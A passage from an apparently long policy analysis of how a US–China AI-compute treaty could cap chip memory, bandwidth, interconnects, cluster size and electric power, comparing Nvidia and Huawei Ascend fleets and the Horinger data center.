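**Bandwidth: (2,500 ÷ 780) ÷ (8.0 ÷ 3.2) ≈ 1.3**

If the parties set a bandwidth cap at the Nvidia fleet's total, China could own 250,000 910Cs, compared with 150,000 under a capacity cap and about 320,000 under a cap on peak speed.

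The utilization estimates discussed earlier widen these figures to ranges of 1.7–2.8 for capacity and 1.0–1.7 for bandwidth. The choice of chip specifications matters less than utilization, since the slightly lower speeds that Blablová and Rahman use for both chips would only reduce the gaps to 2.0 and 1.2. If training consisted mostly of writing answers for reinforcement learning, a B200 would be worth 2.5 910Cs and the bandwidth gap would be 1.0. A cap on peak arithmetic would then slightly favor the Ascend fleet, at 0.8.

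Bandwidth is nearly as fair a unit as peak speed for these two chips, but it is less fair for newer ones. The table takes Rubin's bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The figures for Rubin and the 960DT are manufacturers' claims.

| Chips compared | Number format | Efficiency gap, capacity | Efficiency gap, bandwidth |
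|---|---|---|---|
| B200 and Ascend 910C | BF16 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| B200 and Ascend 950DT | FP8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) and Ascend 950DT | FP4 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) and Ascend 960DT | FP4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The gaps grow because Nvidia has been increasing its chips' arithmetic speed much faster than their memory. From the A100 to Rubin, low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth 11-fold, according to Wing. A memory cap counts only the slower increase. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte to go from nearly three times Huawei's in 2026 to nine times in 2028, so Beijing could find a capacity limit tolerable at signing and very bad two years later.

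Forecasts of bandwidth have not been reliable enough to build into a treaty either. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman calculated that the bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24 percent a year since 2017, compared with 13 percent for other chips. They thought parity was possible in the next generation if those rates continued, but warned that export controls on HBM might prevent it. The next generation is now arriving, and Rubin has 4.8 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. The 960DT would reduce that ratio to two if it meets its specifications in early 2027.

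### High-bandwidth memory as a limited quantity

Few companies can make HBM, which gives it a practical advantage over most other units. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron produce nearly all of it outside China, and Epoch AI names CXMT and XMC as the Chinese suppliers. Memory also makes up nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so companies already have commercial reasons to track it. Monitors at a handful of factories could record most of the supply before it reached a chip.

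They would still miss memory that a state had already stored or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that stockpiled and smuggled HBM could equip about 510,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026, while HBM from Chinese factories could equip only 240,000.

The same scarcity makes an equal limit on HBM awkward. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's lead in usable HBM at 73-fold in 2026, falling to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production increases. A common limit high enough for Nvidia would leave Huawei unrestricted for years, while one near Huawei's supply would shut down almost all of Nvidia's production. If the United States kept its export controls on HBM, China would also have little reason to value its allowance, because it could not legally fill it from abroad.

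Inspectors could open a sample package from finished chips and count the memory stacks, but capacity also depends on how many layers each stack has and how much each layer holds. Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes. Published figures can differ even for one version of a chip. Tom's Hardware lists the B300 with 279 gigabytes, while Blablová and Rahman list it with 288. Bandwidth is harder to check because it also depends on how fast the memory runs, which inspectors cannot learn by counting.

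Huawei's roadmap lists the 950PR with 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, but the first product to use the chip, the Atlas 350 card, has 112 gigabytes at 1.4, according to TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer*. Both figures are exactly seven-eighths of the roadmap's. That would fit one of eight memory modules being missing or switched off, although Huawei may have another explanation. If a treaty counted only active memory, inspectors would need to be sure that nobody could switch the rest back on.

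### Memory that is not HBM

The parties to a cap on HBM would also need to agree on whether the 950PR has any. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0, and TechRadar describes it as proprietary HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory common in phones, partly because the memory modules are too far from the compute dies for HBM in an image said to show the chip. The evidence is thin because it rests on that image and on what CXMT could produce at the time, but the chip's low bandwidth also supports Epoch AI's view.

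Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. If its memory did not count as HBM, the cap would exclude those chips, which account for about 43 percent of the year's combined TPP. Nvidia's B200, B300 and Rubin chips all use standard HBM, so they would all count, and American negotiators would be unlikely to accept this difference.

Referring to an industry standard would not solve this. Epoch AI observes that if Huawei designed the 950PR around memory from one supplier, neither company had much reason to follow a standard interface. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines HBM without product names, using a bandwidth threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory package. A treaty could do the same, but Huawei could then use memory just below the threshold. Counting all memory attached to an accelerator, whatever its type, would be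 safer.

Some chips hardly use attached memory. Groq, an American chip company, builds its accelerators with SRAM, a very fast memory on the logic die. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that Groq's chip has no HBM bandwidth but can move 150 terabytes per second. An HBM cap would count it as zero, while a cap on all bandwidth would count it as almost 19 B200s. The second figure exaggerates the chip's value in training, because SRAM takes up so much silicon that each chip can hold only a small part of a large model. Die area is a better measure here because SRAM on a logic die counts like any other circuit.

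Memory can also be outside the chip package. Huawei's planned Atlas 960E would give up to 4,096 chips access to shared memory across the whole system, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China*. Huawei advertises 4,460 terabytes of memory for its larger Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which has 15,488 chips. That is 288 gigabytes per chip, the same amount a 960DT carries, so the total seems to leave out any memory attached to ordinary processors or separate memory units. A treaty that used Huawei's total would leave out that memory too.

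Shared memory is useful only if the data arrives quickly. The 960DT reads its own memory at 9.6 terabytes per second, while its links carry 2.2 TB/s, probably counting both directions. The gap is much smaller for the 960PR, because its own memory supplies only 2.4 TB/s. An exemption for outside memory would most benefit chips like the 960PR, whose links can bring in data nearly half as fast as their own memory supplies it.

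## Links between chips and cluster size

A chip's links connect it to other chips as well as to outside memory. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. A treaty could therefore limit how fast chips communicate, or how many of them may work as one machine.

### How chips share the work

Developers combine several ways of dividing a training run. In data parallelism, the arrangement described earlier, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different text. The groups combine their corrections, or gradients, after every step.

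If a model is too large for one chip, developers also have to divide the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip several consecutive layers, and each chip passes its output to the chip with the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside every layer, so the chips have to add up their partial results before the layer is complete. Expert parallelism, for mixture-of-experts models, puts the experts (the parts that each process only some of the tokens) on different chips, so the chips have to send each token's data to its experts and return the results.

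The table shows the estimated traffic when eight chips train a model with 72 billion parameters in 80 layers, using 16-bit numbers. The dimensions come from the model described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). That model has no experts, so the expert row is for a hypothetical version that sends each token to eight experts in every layer.

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | Total traffic |
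|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, four times per layer | 600 GB per 8,192 tokens |
| Expert | Some of the experts in each layer | Tokens, to the experts and back | Up to 340 GB per 8,192 tokens |
| Pipeline | Ten consecutive layers | The output of its last layer | 2 GB per 8,192 tokens |
| Data | Its share of a full copy | Gradients | 290 GB per copy, once per step |

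The data-parallel figure is less demanding than it looks because each step covers far more than 8,192 tokens. In the run that Lidin and colleagues describe, each group processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so the figure works out to 6 gigabytes per 8,192 tokens.

Developers therefore try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a scale-up domain and use the slower network for the rest. The next table shows why, assuming that the eight chips use tensor parallelism and do arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak rate.

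| Time per 8,192 tokens | B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.44 s | 1.42 s |
| Sending data within the domain | 0.08 s | 0.19 s |
| Sending the same data over the slower network | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |

On the slower network, a B200 would spend more than three times as long sending data as calculating. A 910C would spend about the same amount of time on each, so the faster chip depends more on its links.

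### Scale-up systems on both sides

Both companies have enlarged their domains to keep more of this traffic on fast links. According to SemiAnalysis, operators can spread a model's experts across dozens of chips in an NVL72 rack without using the outside network. Zuo and colleagues write that the Unified Bus network in CloudMatrix 384 similarly lets tensor-parallel and expert-parallel groups extend beyond a single server.

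| System | Chips | Links per chip (TB/s) | All links (TB/s) | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | 130 | 180 in BF16, 360 in FP8 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.78 | 300 | 300 in BF16 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, announced maximum | 8,192 | 2.0 | 16,000 | 8,000 in FP8 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 1,000 in FP8 |
| Ascend 960 system (announced) | 4,096 | 2.2 | 9,000 | 8,000 in FP8 |
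| Atlas 960 SuperPoD (announced) | 15,488 | 2.2 | 34,000 | 31,000 in FP8 |

Nvidia lists the NVL72 at 360 petaFLOPs per second in BF16, twice the figure in the table. Nvidia's figure appears to include the gain from skipping zeros, since SemiAnalysis gives 2,500 teraFLOPs per second for each chip without it.

CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which gives it 1.7 times the throughput of an NVL72 in BF16. Each 910C also has about 40 percent more link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than a B200, which helps when the work is spread over more chips. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them are full-sized, they contain at least 384,000 chips in total.

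Larger domains use more electricity and fail more often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a chip would fail every five days in an NVL72, every 23 hours in a CloudMatrix 384 and about once an hour in a full Atlas 950. That rate is deliberately high. The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run imply about one failure per chip every six years, which would still mean a failure every six hours in a full Atlas 950.

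It is unclear whether anyone has built the 8,192-chip Atlas 950. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware notes that the one Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 accelerator cards and that Huawei's website does not list the 8,192-chip version. In FP8, the 8,192-chip version would have 23 times the throughput of an NVL72, and the exhibited one about three times. Nvidia's next rack would exceed the exhibited Atlas 950 in FP4. With 72 Rubin chips at their announced training speed, it would reach 2,520 petaFLOPs per second, compared with about 2,050.

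Global Times (2026) reported that the Ascend 960 system is designed for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. The system uses near-packaged optics, which place the parts that convert electrical signals into light close to the chips. TechNode reports that 5,500 near-packaged optics units replace 40,000 conventional optical modules. It also reports that Huawei claims 99.8 percent availability, which nobody outside the company seems to have checked.

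### Capping link speed

A cap on a fleet's total link bandwidth would favor Nvidia. The efficiency gap is 1.4 for the reference fleets in BF16 and 5.6 if the Ascend fleet uses 950DTs and both sides train in FP8. Huawei gives its newer chips a lot of link bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed, which the cap would penalize.

A cap on each chip's links has the opposite effect. Suppose the limit is 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, as in the 2022 American export rules. A B200 would lose two-thirds of its link speed and a 910C less than a quarter. In the tensor-parallel example, sending the data would take 0.25 seconds on either chip. If the chips cannot calculate while they send, the B200's throughput falls by 24 percent and the 910C's by about 4 percent. A B200 would then be worth 2.4 of Huawei's chips instead of 3.1.

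The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers can overlap sending with arithmetic or use more pipeline parallelism. The example also slightly favors the 910C, since eight of them cannot hold everything this model needs in memory during training. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it grows with faster arithmetic, so in FP8 the B200 would lose about 35 percent.

Beijing might like this result, but the cap would not limit how much computing power either side owned. A state could make up for slower links by buying more chips.

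### Capping chips per domain

A limit on the number of chips in a domain would instead restrict Huawei. The table shows the throughput of the largest legal domain under a 72-chip limit. The last column shows how many chips a domain could have if its throughput were capped at that of one GB200 NVL72 in the same number format.

| Chip | Format | Throughput of 72 chips (petaFLOP/s) | Chips allowed under equal throughput |
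|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | BF16 | 180 | 72 |
| Ascend 910C | BF16 | 56 | 230 |
| Ascend 950DT | FP8 | 72 | 360 |
| Ascend 960DT | FP8 | 144 | 180 |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) | FP4 | 2,520 | 20 |

A 72-chip limit would leave Nvidia's rack intact but shrink CloudMatrix to less than a fifth of its size. American negotiators could propose the number as neutral, but Chinese negotiators would immediately see that it favors Nvidia. The equal-throughput limit is fairer, but both companies would oppose it because it would force Huawei to divide its existing systems and Nvidia to divide its Rubin racks into groups of 20 chips.

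Neither limit would reduce the total speed of the two fleets. With 72-chip domains, the Ascend fleet would still have 100,000 chips and a peak of 78 exaFLOPs per second, in about 1,390 domains instead of 260. But more traffic would move to the slower network. For example, training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about 160 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. The model would fit in four CloudMatrix systems, but would need 12 NVL72 racks or 18 domains of 72 910Cs.

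Developers already train models with much smaller domains. The DeepSeek-V3 run used servers of eight H800s and reached about 35 percent of peak BF16 throughput. A domain limit would make training larger models slower and harder to program, but probably would not prevent developers from training them.

Counting domains without limiting their size would be worse. The earlier comparison of an NVL72 and a CloudMatrix 384 gave an efficiency gap of 0.6. If Huawei used full Atlas 950 systems, the gap would be 0.04, and each Huawei system would count the same as an Nvidia rack that has less than a twentieth of its throughput.

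### What counts as one cluster

A training cluster usually contains many domains, so a limit on cluster size must define where one cluster ends. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their host computers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Their examples include a GB200 NVL72, a CloudMatrix 384 and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. In FP16, an NVL72 is equivalent to about 180 H100s and a CloudMatrix to about 300, both far above the draft's limit of 16 H100 equivalents for unmonitored clusters.

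Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. A single 400-gigabit network card is 16 times as fast, so the rule would cover any normal training cluster. But the draft defines the figure as the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts without saying whether to add it up for each host or for the whole network. Thirty hosts with a gigabit connection each would be under the limit if bandwidth is counted per host, but could be over it if bandwidth is counted across the network.

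"In the same place" also needs a definition, since a data center campus can have many buildings. A fixed distance would be easy to check, though operators could build just beyond it.

The condition about working together is the hardest to apply because it depends on how the chips are used. Two data centers could run separate jobs for most of the year and train one model together for a month. The draft forbids owners of small sets of chips from networking them into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing.

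The draft would also let its technical body restrict bandwidth and latency (delay) between chips, so that a monitored data center could run finished models but not train new ones. This would work best if running models needed little communication between chips. SemiAnalysis reports that large mixture-of-experts models also benefit from the NVL72's fast links when serving users, so a restriction tight enough to block training could make running finished models much slower too.

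### Training across distant sites

Developers can now train one model across several sites linked by fairly slow connections. Most methods for doing this descend from DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares the total change in its parameters. Sharing every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the traffic about 100-fold. A later version sends the parameters in fragments to avoid peaks in traffic, and Decoupled DiLoCo lets each site keep training without waiting for the others.

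| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Connection between sites | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 18% of time lost to communication |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | – | 1 Gbit/s | "Negligible" effect on convergence |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | 5.5% of time lost to communication |
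| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | – | 2–5 Gbit/s | Test scores equal to normal training |

The INTELLECT-1 figures come from Lidin and colleagues. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the largest model, described in *DiLoCoX*. They report a 357-fold speedup over ordinary data parallelism on the same slow network, but no developer would choose that setup. Google DeepMind (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

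Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a long run can work. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight B200s, and an average of 17 contributed to each update. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a normal data center on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). These results show that distant training can produce a respectable model, but they don't measure how much it reduces quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the training data differed.

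The 5.5 percent loss covers only the time spent communicating between groups. The batch size and round length imply that the chips achieved about 21 percent of their BF16 peak during the training phase, well below the 30 to 50 percent in the data center runs discussed earlier. Some of that difference may come from waiting for slower groups, because every round was fixed at 20 minutes.

The reported connection speed is also doubtful. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues describe, each group's update is about 2 gigabytes, and every group downloads the updates of all the others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, downloading 16 updates would take more than eight minutes, but the paper gives an average of 70 seconds. That would require about 3.6 gigabits per second for each group, which might be possible if the limit applied to each chip instead of each group.

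Even the higher figure is far below 25 gigabits per second for any one host, so the MIRI draft's bandwidth test would miss this run on the per-host reading, but the condition about working together would catch it. Each group was also large enough to need monitoring on its own, since eight B200s equal about 20 H100s. Groups of six would have been just under the ceiling.

Larger models need more bandwidth, but compression reduces the amount. Decoupled DiLoCo sends one twenty-fourth of the model at every step. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters and ten-second steps, that is about 67 gigabits per second. Two sites training the model with Covenant-72B's compression and sharing updates every 30 steps would need less than 1 gigabit per second. A bandwidth limit low enough to prevent such training would be below the speed of many home internet connections, and a data center could hardly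 serve customers through it.

Researchers disagree about how well these methods will scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew and sometimes outperformed ordinary data parallelism. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* argues that the periodic exchange still needs a lot of bandwidth and works poorly when sites are slow or fail, although it only tested models of up to about a billion parameters. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the approach at the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of California's threshold for large developers.

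Fast links also remain useful inside each site. DiLoCo reduces the traffic of data parallelism, but each site must still hold a complete copy of the model and train it at a reasonable speed. Qi and colleagues relax this requirement by adding pipeline parallelism, which can spread one copy over slower connections. A limit on links within a site would therefore slow the training of very large models more reliably than a limit on links between sites.

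Low-communication training would probably help China more than the United States, because Chinese developers' chips are more mixed and more scattered. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of Google's TPU accelerators, with the slowest groups 18 percent behind the fastest. Waiting for every group would have wasted 16 percent of the available computing time. Their method avoided that loss and achieved similar test scores. Ascend and Nvidia chips differ more from each other than Google's chips do, so combining them would be harder.

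In another test, the same researchers started with four groups and temporarily added 12 more. Training took 38 percent less time, with no clear loss in test scores. A cluster can therefore quadruple and shrink again during a single run, so a treaty that limits cluster size should count every chip that takes part, even briefly.

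## Electric power

Every chip, link and memory stack in a cluster uses electricity, so a limit on power would cover all of them. Negotiators would not have to define a chip, a die or a cluster, but they would have to specify what the power figure includes, because published figures for a single data center can differ nearly twofold depending on what they count.

### What the megawatts refer to

A power cap could refer to at least six quantities.

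| Quantity | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chip rating | The power a chip can draw continuously, according to its manufacturer |
| Server draw | Everything in a server or rack, including ordinary processors and fans |
| IT load | All the servers, storage and network equipment on a site |
| Facility draw | IT load plus cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion |
| Grid connection | The most that a site may take from the public grid |
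| Annual energy | Facility draw added up over a year, in megawatt-hours |

A site's overhead is the ratio of its total power draw to the power its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI estimates this ratio at about 1.3 for a typical AI data center, so 100 megawatts of computing equipment needs about 130 megawatts in total.

A cap on annual energy limits how much a site is used over the year, while the other five units limit what it can do at any moment. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. Under an annual energy cap at that level, its owner could build a 200-megawatt site instead, run it for six months and finish the same training in half the time.

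Chip power ratings are the easiest figures to find, but they leave out much of the power a system uses. SemiAnalysis gives 1,200 watts for each B200 in a GB200 rack, and Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 700 watts. With 100,000 chips each, the Nvidia reference fleet is rated at 120 megawatts and the Ascend fleet at 70. The Nvidia fleet has 3.2 times the peak BF16 speed on 1.7 times the rated power, or 1.9 times the speed per watt. Including networking widens the gap. According to SemiAnalysis, each CloudMatrix 384 contains 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert signals between electricity and light. The chips inside an NVL72 communicate over copper cables, which need much less power.

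### From megawatts to training throughput

Converting a site's power to training throughput takes three steps. Facility draw divided by overhead gives the IT load, which divided by the power per installed chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by what each chip delivers gives the total:

**Training throughput = facility draw ÷ overhead ÷ power per installed chip × delivered throughput per chip**

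Power per installed chip is the power draw of a whole system divided by its number of accelerators, so it includes each chip's share of the power used by switches, processors and fans.

In the best public comparison of the two systems, SemiAnalysis estimates that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72. The NVL72's draw is commonly cited as 145 kilowatts, though a negotiator would want to check this with a meter. At that figure, the CloudMatrix would draw about 595 kilowatts. The table applies these figures to 100 megawatts of facility power, assuming an overhead factor of 1.3 and 40 percent of peak BF16 speed on both sides.

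| Step | Nvidia B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Facility draw | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| IT load | 77 MW | 77 MW |
| Power per installed chip | 2.01 kW | 1.55 kW |
| Chips | 38,200 | 49,700 |
| Peak throughput | 95 exaFLOP/s | 39 exaFLOP/s |
| Delivered throughput | 38 exaFLOP/s | 15.5 exaFLOP/s |

The Nvidia chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as the Ascend chips. A training run of 10^27 operations would take the Nvidia site about ten months and the Ascend site about two years. To finish in the same time, the Ascend site would need about 246 megawatts. The full reference fleet of 100,000 B200s draws about 262 megawatts with overhead. An Ascend fleet would need 320,000 chips to match it and would draw about 645 megawatts.

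An error in the 145-kilowatt figure would change the number of chips on both sides but not the gap between them. The ratio of the two systems' power use per operation matters much more, and it is an outside estimate. The text of SemiAnalysis's article gives the CloudMatrix's power use per operation as 2.5 times the other system's, while the subtitle gives 2.6 and Tom's Hardware, reporting on an earlier version, gives 2.3. In a separate article on SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, SemiAnalysis calculated that roughly 200 megawatts of cooling could serve about 110,000 GB200 chips. That works out to 1.8 kilowatts per chip instead of 2.0, which would raise the gap to 2.7.

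Software and number formats add more uncertainty. The utilization estimates discussed earlier put the gap between 2.0 and 3.2. If the Nvidia side trained in FP8 while the 910Cs stayed in 16 bits, the gap could approach 5 on paper. For work limited by memory bandwidth, SemiAnalysis's figures imply a gap of only 1.9.

Climate also affects the result if the cap applies to facility draw. Horinger, a data center hub in Inner Mongolia, northern China, has an average annual temperature of 6.7 degrees Celsius, which lowers cooling costs, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026). If overhead there were 1.15 instead of 1.3, an Ascend site could run 13 percent more chips on the same facility draw, and the gap would fall to about 2.2. A cap on IT load would not give cold places this advantage.

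### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers in Horinger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data center's capacity, mainly from satellite images. They identified the cooling units at each building and estimated how much heat units of that type and size could remove. Since almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, a building's cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment it can support.

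Epoch AI excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The cooling units at the four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT load. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked this figure against the capacity of the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Three of the buildings appeared to be running, based partly on colored "ghosts" that moving fan blades had left in the images.

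The images do not show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips went into service four months after their sale. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. If each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

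Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an operating IT load of 170 megawatts. This is lower than 286 megawatts because Epoch AI left out the building that is not yet running and assumed that equipment fills about 76 percent of the racks. Epoch AI's ranking of data centers by power listed Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
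| IT power | 170 MW | about 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 7% |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,200 | 40% |

A treaty that compared megawatts would therefore overstate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of 2.5. If it counted the 286 megawatts that the cooling units could support, Horinger's share of the power would rise to 30 percent, more than four times its share of the computing.

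This 2.5 matches the gap calculated for the reference fleets, but the match is weak confirmation because both calculations probably rely on the same estimate of chip efficiency. Epoch AI uses assumptions about efficiency to convert power to computing capacity, and Xataka attributes the 2.5-fold difference in efficiency to SemiAnalysis. Computing capacity per megawatt also varies among sites with Huawei's chips. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI describes another data center in Inner Mongolia, which it thinks uses the 910C. That site has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, or about 560 per megawatt, 17 percent more than at Horinger.

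Official statistics offer a rough check on the chip estimate. According to ABC Color, the Horinger New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages, and local documents put its total installed AI computing power at 146,000 petaFLOPs per second. If that is a 16-bit figure, Huawei's campus would account for nearly 60 percent of it, which is plausible. If it is an 8-bit figure, Epoch AI's estimate of 160,000 for the campus alone would exceed the official total for the area.

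### Fairness and correction factors

If both sides were limited to the same number of megawatts, a side that relied on the 910C would have about 40 percent of the training throughput of a side using B200s. China could object, as it could to a cap on die area, that American export controls caused much of the difference. Its abundant electricity would give it another reason to dislike a power cap. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. SemiAnalysis argues that this abundance lets Huawei build large, power-intensive systems to make up for its weaker chips.

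China can make up for less efficient chips by using more electricity, which costs relatively little. A local official quoted by ABC Color said data centers in Horinger pay about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the extra 146 megawatts that an Ascend site needs to match a 100-megawatt Nvidia site would cost about $64 million a year. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger's 170 megawatts at $6.4 billion. A power cap would take this cheap option away from China but leave Nvidia's efficiency advantage in place.

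In the short run, however, a common limit might restrict the United States more. At the reference fleets' power per chip, Huawei's expected 2026 output would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT load and Nvidia's about 12. These figures are crude because both companies also make other models, but China is clearly short of chips rather than electricity. Beijing could therefore accept an equal power cap without much immediate sacrifice, but the cap would become more restrictive as Huawei's production grew.

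The parties could correct for the difference by counting each megawatt of 910Cs as 0.4 of a megawatt. A cap of 1,000 corrected megawatts would then allow either 1,000 megawatts of B200s or 2,500 megawatts of 910Cs, which would have about the same training throughput.

Such a factor would have to be specific to each chip model. If the treaty gave China 2.5 times as many megawatts, China could use them to run Nvidia chips, which its leading laboratories already use, and get 2.5 times the American throughput. But inspectors can apply a factor for each model only if they know which chips each building contains and how much power each type draws. With that much access, they might as well count the chips and multiply by an agreed speed.

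A correction factor also becomes outdated when either side's chips improve. If Huawei's chips came to do 50% more work per watt and the factor stayed the same, the Ascend side would have 1.5 times the Nvidia side's throughput. If Nvidia made that improvement instead, the Ascend side would have two-thirds of the Nvidia side's throughput.

This could happen by early 2028, when Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to open with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs and an IT load of about 135 megawatts. The building would have about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, far fewer than the present buildings, mostly because Epoch AI rates the 910C by its 16-bit speed and the 950DT by its 8-bit speed. If both sides trained in FP8, B200s would perform about 4.4 times as many operations per megawatt as the chips in this building. A factor of 2.5, set for the 910C in BF16, would then leave the Ascend side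 with 57 percent of the Nvidia side's throughput.

### Getting more from each megawatt

A power cap would slow growth in computing capacity but would not stop it, because an owner could comply fully and still replace old chips with more efficient ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, which implies that computing per megawatt at the largest sites has been rising by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, an owner who kept replacing old chips could double a site's capacity in two years without using more power.

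Companies don't need a treaty to pursue these gains. *Tokens per watt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Huawei introduced "tokens per watt" as a metric for its data center equipment. If a treaty capped a facility's power draw, better cooling and power supplies would also help, because the power saved could go to the chips.

An owner could also get more computing out of a power cap by running more chips more slowly. Blablová and Rahman list the B200 at 2,250 teraFLOPs per second and 1,000 watts, and the version in GB200 racks at 2,500 teraFLOPs per second and 1,200 watts, which is 11 percent more speed for 20 percent more power. A cap of 100 megawatts on chip ratings would allow 100,000 chips at 1,000 watts or 83,000 at 1,200 watts, and the larger fleet would be 8 percent faster overall. Even lower settings might increase the gain, but they would require more chips for the same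 power. This mostly helps the side that can get plenty of chips, for now the American one.

### Whose megawatts count

Many sites do several kinds of work. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans to train on them, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by TechNode (2026). The chips would need roughly 280 megawatts at the power per chip that Epoch AI's Horinger projection implies, and the whole project aims for about a gigawatt. If a treaty counted the whole site, it would limit DeepSeek's service to its users as much as its research. If it counted only power used for training, DeepSeek could exceed the limit by switching the same chips to training, and inspectors could not detect the change from the site's electricity meter.

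A power meter would also understate what sites with unused capacity could do, because idle chips draw less power. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, estimated that the average utilization of GPUs in Chinese computing centers was below 30 percent, ABC Color reports. If idle chips drew no power, a site that averaged 30 percent of its maximum all year would use as much energy as it would by running at full power for 110 days. In 110 days, the Nvidia reference fleet could almost finish a run of 10^27 operations. A cap on annual energy would permit this if the owner shut the fleet down for the rest of the year, while a cap on installed capacity would count unused chips in full.

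A limit on grid connections would be the easiest to avoid, because both countries have data centers that produce their own electricity. TechSpot reports that SpaceX's AI company powered up Colossus 2 with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which a count of Tennessee's grid connections would have missed. In China, Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the energy company Envision is building wind farms for its Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia. The wind farms can generate up to 420 megawatts, and the first two phases of the campus need 240. But they should average only 35 to 40 percent of their maximum, or about 150 to 170 megawatts, so Envision is adding batteries and will still need other power. The site would consume less than the wind farms' capacity but more than it takes from the grid, so neither figure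 would accurately measure its consumption.

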